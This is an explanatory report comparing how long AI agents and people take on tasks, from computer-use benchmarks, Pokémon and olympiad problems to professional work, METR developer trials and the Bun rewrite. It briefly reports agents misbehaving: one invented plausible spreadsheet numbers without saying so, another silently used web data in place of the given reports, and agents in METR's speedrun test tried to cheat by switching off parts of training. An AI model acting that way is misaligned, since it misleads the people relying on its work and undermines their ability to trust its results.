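Sending several actions at once also saves time. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra only one action per screenshot, at a higher effort setting, its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds with the same score. The same agent's time can also vary a lot between runs. In one run, it cleaned up a column of film titles in seven rounds and 97 seconds, entering formulas for successive rows. In another, it filled the whole column at once and finished in two rounds and 40 seconds.

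Writing takes up less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 90 seconds. At the 49 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured at low effort, its 1,579 tokens take 32 seconds to write. The test machine takes another 14 seconds. Sending requests, reading prompts and running the agent's own software probably take up most of the remaining 44 seconds.

This overhead makes agents much slower than people on very short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests small operations on web interfaces. Its fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person, and its slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds per success. That implies a person took just over three seconds. An agent can barely make one request in that time.

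Agents look much better on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains workflows, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails, that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at high effort on 52 of them. It took 15 minutes on average, about six times faster than the human median. It earned 75% of the available points, including partial credit, so it fully completed fewer than three quarters of the tasks.

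Agents can earn many points without finishing many tasks. In June, the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* earned 55% of the points but completed only 21% of the tasks. In the paper's analysis of task length, no model completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. GPT-6 Astra is much stronger, and it fully completed 13 of its 52 tasks at all four effort settings, taking about 14 minutes each at high effort. If those 13 were mainly shorter tasks, as the June results suggest, its speed ratio on finished work is lower than six.

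### Delay and poor play in Pokémon

An agent may be slow because each action takes a long time or because it needs too many actions. Pokémon Blue, a 1990s Game Boy game, illustrates both. In March 2025, independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing it. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the first run took 813 hours. Zhang kept improving the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, during that run. He left the harness unchanged during a second run, which took 406.5 hours. The report gives no human time, but if an ordinary player needs about 30 hours, the second run had a speed ratio of about 0.07.

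The first run took about 106,500 actions and the second about 36,800. The average time per action therefore rose from 27 to 40 seconds, and the second run finished in half the time only because it needed about a third as many actions. Delay was still a serious handicap, since at 40 seconds per action an agent can take only 2,700 actions in 30 hours, less than a thirteenth of the number in the second run.

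The agent also often played poorly. Gemini could hardly read the Game Boy screen, so the harness extracted information from the game's memory and supplied it as text. Once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. It needed seven attempts to beat the final opponents.

Anthropic's Claude models had more trouble and didn't finish the sister game, Pokémon Red, until May 2026. One spent three days wandering around a single city, according to *on getting unstuck*, and another decided that it could escape from a cave only by letting all its Pokémon faint. Even a model that wrote ten times faster might still have wandered the city for seven hours. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually won with less help in some respects. According to *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, the harness no longer included hints for understanding the screen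 or a second Claude that checked whether the first was stuck. Much of the improvement probably came from the model playing better.

Later runs are faster but still slow by human standards. In September 2026, Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text, finished Pokémon Red in under a week (Downing, 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*). It needed Claude Opus 5 to help it get past dead ends. GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to complete the puzzle game Portal (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). Most people need only a few hours.

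Tang and colleagues tested models on 50 web and game tasks with time pressure, such as winning an auction or steering a moving snake. To separate the effect of delay from ability, they ran the tasks with the clock either running or stopped while the model was thinking. With the clock stopped, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. With it running, Claude completed 14% and Gemini 24%, because they often worked out what to do too late.

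In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time, against 32% for the best agent. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people only 7%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. Quick reactions aren't enough by themselves, since Jev responds in less than a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. Pokémon mostly waits for the player to act, so a slow model can take hours longer without losing the game.

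### What failed runs cost

Suppose the billing agent's run takes a minutes, checking the result takes c minutes, and each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If the agent starts again after every failure, the chance that run k is the first to succeed is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The average number of runs is then 1/p, and the average time to an accepted result is

$$E[T] = \frac{a + c}{p}$$

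With 30 minutes per run, a 10-minute check and a 25% success rate, the average time to a successful result is (30 + 10) / 0.25 = 160 minutes. The expert takes 120 minutes, so the agent's speed ratio is 0.75, or 0.81 if the expert's work gets the same check, even though a single run takes only a quarter of the expert's time. To beat 120 minutes, the agent needs to succeed more than a third of the time. Some waits are much longer than the average, since one job in ten will need more than eight runs, or more than 320 minutes.

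A company might still prefer the agent, even though the result arrives later. The agent needs four checks on average, so a person spends 40 minutes on the job instead of two hours.

The formula relies heavily on runs being independent, which METR's runs with GPT-5 already contradicted. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. On average, a single run completed 87.2% of the tasks. If failures were independent, the model would have completed almost every task at least once in five runs, but it completed only 88%.

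Even when the agent can do every task, differences in difficulty raise the average completion time. Suppose the agent succeeds 45% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. Its overall success rate is still 25%, but the easier tasks take 89 minutes on average and the harder ones 800. The overall average is 444 minutes, compared with 160 if every task had a 25% success rate. It therefore makes sense for the agent to give up after a few failures and hand the task to a person.

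Runs can also build on each other. If the reviewer explains what is wrong, the agent can correct its draft instead of starting from scratch. Suppose each correction takes 10 minutes, plus 10 for the check, and succeeds half the time. Corrections then take 40 minutes on average when they are needed. The first run and its check also take 40 minutes, and the first run fails 75% of the time, so the expected total is 70 minutes. The agent is 1.7 times as fast as the expert even though its first attempt usually fails.

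## Completion times on problems with a checkable answer

Contest problems, puzzles and well-defined calculations have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so it is clear when an AI system has finished. These problems should therefore give the clearest comparisons of AI and human speed. However, testers usually publish the system's score and often its cost, but rarely how long it took.

### The mathematics olympiad

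The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils. They sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems, for an average of 90 minutes per problem. They write proofs as answers, and the maximum score is 42 points.

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems on the problems. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved one problem in minutes and two others in up to three days, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Compared with a contestant's 90 minutes, 19 seconds is a speed ratio of 284, and three days is a ratio of 0.02, or about 50 times slower.

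People also had to translate the problems into a formal language before these systems could start, as VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* notes. The 19-second time is too short to include that translation.

A year later, Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level with 35 points. They solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, according to Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini Deep Think also finished within the 4.5-hour limit. The longest time for a solved problem thus fell from about three days to at most 4.5 hours, a factor of 16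 or more.

Deep Think explores several solutions at the same time, which Google calls parallel thinking. Neither company said how many attempts its system made. The time limit still applies to the result, but the computing behind it could equal one long chain of reasoning or thousands.

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, both scored the maximum 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit, but it doesn't give the limit or the number of attempts. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, including Kimi K3, and reported full marks for each, but no times. The published times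 are no more precise than they were in 2025.

### What a time limit shows

If a company announces that its system solved all three problems in a session within the contest limit, that gives only an upper bound on the system's time. The system could have taken 10 minutes, making it 27 times faster than a contestant who used the whole session, or 265 minutes, making it barely faster.

The contestants' times are just as vague, because the olympiad gives no points for finishing early. Someone who solves two problems in three hours normally spends the rest of the session on the third. An AI system may do the same, so its total time can include hours spent on a problem it never solved.

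A system can finish on time and still be slower than a contestant on each problem. A contestant works on the three problems one after another, but a company can run three copies of its model at once, one per problem, and give each the full session. If each copy needs four hours, the system finishes half an hour early. But a contestant has an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the system's speed ratio on each is 90 / 240, or about 0.4. At 75 tokens per second, a model can write a chain of more than a million tokens in four hours, 12 times what the billing agent wrote.

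Wei also listed how long top humans take on several tests, from about 0.1 minutes for a grade-school word problem to about 100 minutes for an olympiad problem. Like METR's time horizons, these are human times, not the model's. The olympiad figure must be rounded, since contestants have slightly less time than that per problem on average.

*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, argues that someone outside the AI companies should set and publish the conditions for such tests. It also objects to companies claiming their solutions were "officially graded" when they had only consulted a few individual graders. An outside arbiter could also record when each proof arrived, which would replace the upper bound on completion time with a measurement.

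### Research calculations in physics

Some calculations take experts longer than any contest problem. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. They estimate that a world expert without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical one, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. The problems apply known methods to new cases, and their answers are hard to guess and weren't publicly available.

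The agents could search the web and write and run scripts. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, with one run at each. The remaining problem was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the five agents solved it.

Chandra and colleagues report costs and tokens but no completion times. Cost doesn't establish time, as the results for the five agents show:

| Agent | Solved | Cost per problem | Tokens written per problem | Writing time at 45 tokens per second |
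|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | 18,400 | 7 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | 143,000 | 53 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | 115,000 | 43 min |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $0.75 | 460,000 | 171 min |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | 194,000 | 72 min |

DeepSeek was the cheapest agent and wrote by far the most tokens. Per problem, it cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra but wrote 25 times as many. The last column uses the same speed for all five agents to make their times comparable. In practice their speeds differ, and Opus would need only 25 minutes at the 94 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured.

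GPT-6 Astra's measured speed is 45 tokens per second at maximum effort, the setting used in this test, so seven minutes is a fair estimate of the time it spent writing. If the agent had done nothing but write, it would have been about 70 times faster than an expert who needed a full eight-hour working day.

It also had to wait for its scripts, which ran on a small virtual machine with two processors. Some problems need heavy numerical work, such as simulating fluid flow over a plate in three dimensions. If the scripts and other waiting took nine times as long as the writing, the average problem would take about 70 minutes and the ratio would fall to 7. The test limited most runs to eight hours, so even the slowest successful ones took no longer than an expert's full day. A set of linked problems about the electronic structure of atoms and solids had a total limit of 20 hours.

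On one problem, the human completion time depends on which expert is chosen. The task is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole releases information, in a four-dimensional model. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct the original calculation. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer in 13,000 tokens, which takes about five minutes. DeepSeek gave a wrong answer after writing 3.9 million tokens. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

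The speed ratio of 70 also assumes that checking takes no time. The graders could check a number immediately because an expert had already done the calculation, but a physicist using an agent for new research has no answer to compare with. If the physicist had to repeat the calculation by hand to check it, the agent would save no time. There are usually quicker ways to check, such as testing a special case with a known answer or asking a second agent to solve the problem independently.

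Repeating the work by hand isn't fully reliable either. The graders first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

### ARC-AGI puzzles

The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds per task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

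In *H-ARC* (2024), participants took almost 29 minutes on average for a session with the first version's evaluation set. If they had five tasks each, that is up to 5.8 minutes per task, more than ten times the foundation's figure. But the session also included instructions and a quiz, and participants had up to three attempts at each task. They also had to draw their answers by colouring cells on a screen, which probably took some of them longer than finding the rule.

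For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a median of 2.2 minutes for tasks that people completed, less than half of the 5-minute average. A few slow solvers raise an average more than a median, and many of the puzzles in that study didn't make it into the final test. The 407 participants were members of the public with varied backgrounds, so these aren't expert times.

OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private tasks from the first version in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it made six attempts at each task, at a cost of $26.80 per task, and used 33.5 million tokens in total, or about 56,000 per attempt. Even with all six attempts running at once, o3 would have had to write about 1,900 tokens per second in each to match a person's 30 seconds. The fastest model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in November 2026 wrote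 1,581 per second. So o3 was slower than the average person, going by the foundation's figure. It would have needed only about 160 tokens per second to match the 5.8 minutes from *H-ARC*.

OpenAI also had o3 tested with 1,024 attempts per task, which used 172 times as much computing. At 75 tokens per second, the attempts at one task would take almost nine days if run one after another, or about 12 minutes if run all at once. The cost would be about the same either way, so it is no better a guide to time here than in physics.

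Today's models solve nearly all of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second in November 2026, but gives no times. At 45 tokens per second, a model can write 13,500 tokens in the 300 seconds a person takes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index at maximum effort. If a puzzle needed that many, the model would take 10 minutes, twice as long as a person. At lower effort, it might well be faster than a person.

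The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers tested each game on ten people who had never seen it, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The official score ignores time. It compares the number of actions an AI system needs to finish a level with the number a typical successful person needs. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, so a model can think for an hour before every move and still get full marks. The foundation considered measuring time and computing as well, but chose actions as a single measure of efficiency. Time limits don't constrain AI systems much either. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a preview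 competition had a limit of eight hours for three games. That is 160 minutes per game, over 20 times as long as the later median human attempt.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games in September. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was very probably slower than people.

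The cost of the 99.9% run suggests that the model took much longer per game than a person. The run cost $18,817, or $342 per game, which is about 150 times what GPT-6 Astra cost per physics problem. If it wrote as many tokens per dollar as it did in physics, it wrote 2.7 million per game, which would take almost 16 hours at the 48 tokens per second of the high-effort setting used for this run. It probably wrote less, because an agent playing a game rereads a long history before each move, and much of the money may have gone on that. But even a tenth as much writing would take about an hour and a half, compared with a person's 7.4 minutes. We can't tell from the cost whether a game took two hours or fifteen, but it is very unlikely to have taken only seven minutes.

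ARC Prize published one comparison of times, which tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness carries over only the model's visible notes from one move to the next, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning. On games the model solved with both, runs with the second harness were about 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens. With the standard harness, the model had apparently spent much of its time repeating earlier reasoning.

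### Why some short problems favour models

GPT-6 Astra was probably much faster than experts on the physics problems and much slower than ordinary people on the ARC-AGI games, although both are self-contained. One difference is that the physics problems require more knowledge. Chandra and colleagues note that on one problem a person couldn't understand the notation without looking up an earlier paper. The models had largely memorised such papers. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still solved 46 of the 50 problems. An expert may spend hours finding a formula and reconstructing how it works, and the model can skip most of that.

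The ARC-AGI games are designed to require no such knowledge. A person can see in a second that some coloured cells form an object and that the object has moved. A model has to work this out from the grid and describe it in text after every move, which can take thousands of tokens.

A self-contained problem also spares the model most of the delays agents face elsewhere. The physics agents had a precise question and could stop as soon as they had an answer. They didn't have to ask a colleague what the question meant, wait for permission or run a laboratory experiment. Developers can also train models on many such problems because a program can mark the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field when they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether they are right.

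Research seldom begins with a question that has a checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, found a question worth asking and made it calculable. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is equally interesting, and in their experience current agents are poor at this. If a physicist spends nine days finding the right calculation and one day doing it, an agent that does the calculation instantly shortens the project from ten days to nine.

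## Completion times on professional work and research

A program can't grade most professional work. A person has to read a financial forecast, for example, to judge its quality, and that can take an hour or more, often far longer than an AI system needs to write it.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long professional work takes to do and to review. It covers 1,320 tasks, such as preparing slides, spreadsheets and reports, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's result with the professional's without being told which was which.

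### How review shrinks a 90-fold lead

The professionals reported from memory how long each task had taken them, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the times. The average was 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours), but the paper's summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 hours.

The models' times were measured. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, taking about four and a half minutes per task. But its result beat the professional's only 39% of the time, and graders needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a task they hadn't seen before.

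Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated what happens if an expert asks the model first. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the whole job by hand when it isn't good enough, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the retry formula gives (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes. The same calculations for older models give these speed ratios:

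| Model | Beats the professional | Model's time | No review | One attempt, then by hand | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 min | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 min | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 min | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 min | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 is the slowest of the four models but saves the most time, because its work is accepted more often. GPT-4o is the fastest, but an expert who relied on it would finish later than one who didn't use it. Given how long the review takes, a model has to succeed about 28% of the time to save any time.

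A faster model would save the expert little time. GPT-5's ratio with retries would rise only from 1.39 to 1.45 if it answered instantly, but to 3.6 if it took just as long and always succeeded. Beyond that, the expert can save time only by reviewing faster.

Some of the assumptions count against the model. An attempt is good enough only if it beats the professional's work, so a tie is a failure. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker, and they called only 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic. A company that accepts anything usable could therefore use at least 82% of GPT-5's results, which raises the ratio to 2.9.

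The graders also had to read the task for the first time and compare at least two results, so a manager who had written the request would probably need less than 109 minutes for the review. With a 30-minute review, the ratio is 4.6 by the original standard and 9.6 if any usable result is accepted. Professionals' work usually gets reviewed too, and adding the same 109 minutes to the professional's time raises the original ratio from 1.39 to 1.8.

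Other assumptions favour the model. The retry calculation gives every task the same 39% chance of success, but models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. As with the billing agent, such differences raise the average time. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the retry figures are too pessimistic overall, because an expert would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. It isn't clear from the data which effect is larger.

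The tasks also came with complete instructions, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to write them. In a separate test, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, and GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. If the expert has to spend an extra half hour writing a full request, the ratio with retries falls from 1.39 to 1.26.

GPT-5's speed ratio could plausibly be from about 1 to 10, depending mostly on how good the work has to be and how long it takes to check. A company gets the 90-fold speedup only if nobody checks the work. Reviewers rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic because of potential harms such as insulting a customer or a wrong diagnosis. That is just under 2% of all its results, which may be tolerable for internal slides but not for medical advice.

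These are 2025 models, and newer ones should win more often. But in these calculations, even a perfect model stays below a ratio of 4 unless the review gets shorter.

### Quick work with invented data

In GDPval, people reported their own times. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and agents working on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any tools. They ran four agents on the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands.

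On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The paper's introduction says agents are up to 96.6% faster, but that figure matches the reduction in the number of actions. The number of actions is a poor measure of speed because an agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person's action may be typing a short phrase.

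The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, and their measured times didn't include checking their work. Suppose a person needs 100 minutes and an agent 12. If checking takes the same share of the person's time as in GDPval, it adds 27 minutes. If half the agent's runs succeed, an accepted result takes (12 + 27) / 0.5, or 78 minutes, on average. The agent is then about 1.3 times as fast as the person, rather than more than eight times as fast.

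The way the agents failed makes a quick check risky. One agent, asked to copy data from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, couldn't read the pictures and entered plausible numbers without saying so. A reviewer would have to compare the entries with the bills to notice, which is much of the original job. Another agent couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had been given, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

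Even successful agent runs didn't always match the quality of people's work. Two of the three people who designed a company web page made versions for phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made only a laptop version. People also formatted their documents and spreadsheets more carefully. A client who wanted these extras would have to add the time they take to the agent's total.

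The agents were much better at steps that a short program can carry out. Manus failed one data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person found the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. It's only one example, but it suggests that people can get some of the time savings by handing agents one step at a time.

About a quarter of the freelancers' 48 sessions involved AI tools. People who asked AI for help with particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who let it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its work. But three quarters of the AI users asked for help with steps, so the slowdown is based on only about three people, who may also have been less skilled to begin with.

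### More time helped people more than agents

Research often has no clear finishing point, because someone can always look for a faster method or a more accurate model. Instead of timing how long the work takes, testers can give people and agents the same budget and compare their results, as they did in RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of machine-learning research problems. In a July note on measuring agents' research ability, METR (2026) says that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 research benchmark, showed the same pattern.

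When the curves cross like this, the speed ratio depends on the score you need. Suppose an agent reaches 60 points in one hour and then stalls at 70, while a person reaches 60 points in five hours and 80 in twelve. The agent is five times as fast if 60 points are enough. If the project needs 80, the agent never gets there, and its work helps only if the person can build on it.

METR compares finding improvements to picking apples. An agent can quickly pick the low apples, which are easy improvements such as adjusting a setting or applying a known trick, but on a second run it mostly searches the same branches. A person is slower but can reach higher. This would explain why doubling an agent's budget doesn't double its gains, even when the agent outperforms a person on the first $1,000.

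To test newer models, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked a language model to estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls these estimates highly uncertain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work.

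METR then ran six agents, each with a budget of up to about $10,000, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, or roughly one second each. METR estimates that a person would need 16 to 24 hours to make a similar improvement.

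The agents were as cost-effective as human experts up to a budget of at most $3,300, the price of 22 hours of an expert's time. Above that, experts achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the better models' changes were good enough to include, so even the easy improvements needed review. The agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

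In most runs, 70 to 90% of the cost came from experiments rather than the models. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to four powerful machines and ran many experiments they probably didn't need. But cheaper experiments would hardly have changed where the curves crossed, because the agents had stopped finding improvements.

The crossing point has probably moved since then. Within about a year, models went from no real gain to a small one, and the newest model METR tested was Opus 4.8. In April, METR (2026) noted that contestants had also credited agents with four recent records in the contest itself. If agents' gains stop levelling off sooner than people's, the curves will no longer cross, and a single speed ratio will make sense again.

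### Whether developers finish sooner with AI

Agents that succeed on METR's software tasks are typically several times faster than people, but a developer who uses one still has to explain the task, wait, read the code and fix any errors. METR tested whether developers save time once these steps are included.

Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). This is a speed ratio of 0.84 for working with AI compared with working without it.

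These developers were hard to beat because they already knew their code, as did the maintainers in METR's repository experiment. The same tools could well have saved a newcomer time. The tools also dated from early 2025.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the new one, so the ratios of time without AI to time with it were 1.22 and 1.04. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both include no effect.

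METR doesn't trust these results because so many developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that AI shortens from 20 hours each to 2, all ten take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it. AI makes the work 1.8 times as fast. But if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial would show no speedup. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

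The first trial may have had the same problem to some degree. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they didn't submit important or daunting tasks that they wanted to use AI for. They also left out large, open-ended projects, which were harder to describe but might have benefited more from AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tasks people were willing to submit and may not apply to all their work.

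Timing also became unreliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken them. A task might take an hour of wall-clock time but only 10 minutes of the developer's working time.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings without a trial. It uses 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

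Only the time with AI is measured here. The time without AI is a model's estimate for work that nobody did by hand, and some of that work might never have been done without AI. Asking people how long the work would have taken isn't a reliable alternative. METR (2026) warns in a report on its own survey of AI users that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

AI probably saves these developers time now, as METR also believes. But the randomised trials can't confirm that it makes them several times faster, and the methods that produce such large estimates don't measure how long people would have taken without AI.

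### Sixty hours to attack HAWK

By mid-2026, AI systems had completed some much larger projects. HAWK is an experimental digital signature system meant to stay secure even against quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and wasn't in use. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its designers include researchers at Leiden and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica.

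Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several agents did the work over a week with one Anthropic researcher, who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project.

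HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Two years is 292 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio isn't a meaningful speed comparison, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK day and night, may not have tried this approach, and didn't find the attack. No one has timed an expert who did, so there is no human time to compare with the 60 hours. An expert might have needed a few weeks after having the right idea, or might never have had it.

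The attack was also well suited to AI. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that it extends well-known tools and doesn't need fundamentally new mathematics. A system that has read the literature and can try many combinations has an advantage on such problems, but may not have one on problems that need a new theory.

The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it could be run as a program on a weakened version of the system. Anthropic's second result, an attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, was harder to check. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Even if Claude had found the attack instantly, the total time would have fallen only from about five weeks to four. The researchers' several hundred hours of work included learning the cryptography, so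 specialists would have been faster.

METR's own evaluations have a similar delay. Its roughly 1,000 test runs of a new model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because systems break down and several people have to check for cheating and correct the scores.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and up to 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

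Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Comparing that estimate with the agents' measured 11 days gives a speed ratio of about 33 in calendar time. If the engineers had needed only six months, the ratio would be about 17. Sumner also says the team would never have attempted the translation by hand, so the comparison is with a human project that would not have happened.

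Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. By the afternoon of the second day, the agents had added more than 750,000 lines, but none of the new program worked yet. They then had to fix about 16,000 errors before it would compile, and then get the tests to pass. Server problems also caused delays. Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed, so one slow search could freeze the work for minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

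The agents could work this fast because people didn't have to check every line. Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million checks, also worked on the new version, and two other agents reviewed each piece of code. Sumner read a lot of the code but couldn't have read all of it. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read the million new lines, which would have used up all the time saved.

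Work continued after the new code passed the tests. The translation had introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the code went through 11 rounds of automated security review. Its first large-scale use began on 17 June, 45 days after the project started, when Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that it was running there by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program. A full year is about 8 times as long as those 45 days, but the comparison is a little unfair because engineers working by hand would also have needed some time for testing and release.

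Bun's high ratio came partly from a stronger model than the ones in GDPval, but the task also suited AI agents unusually well. It had three advantages that a request for a market analysis rarely has. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, the work could be split among many agents, and tests already existed.

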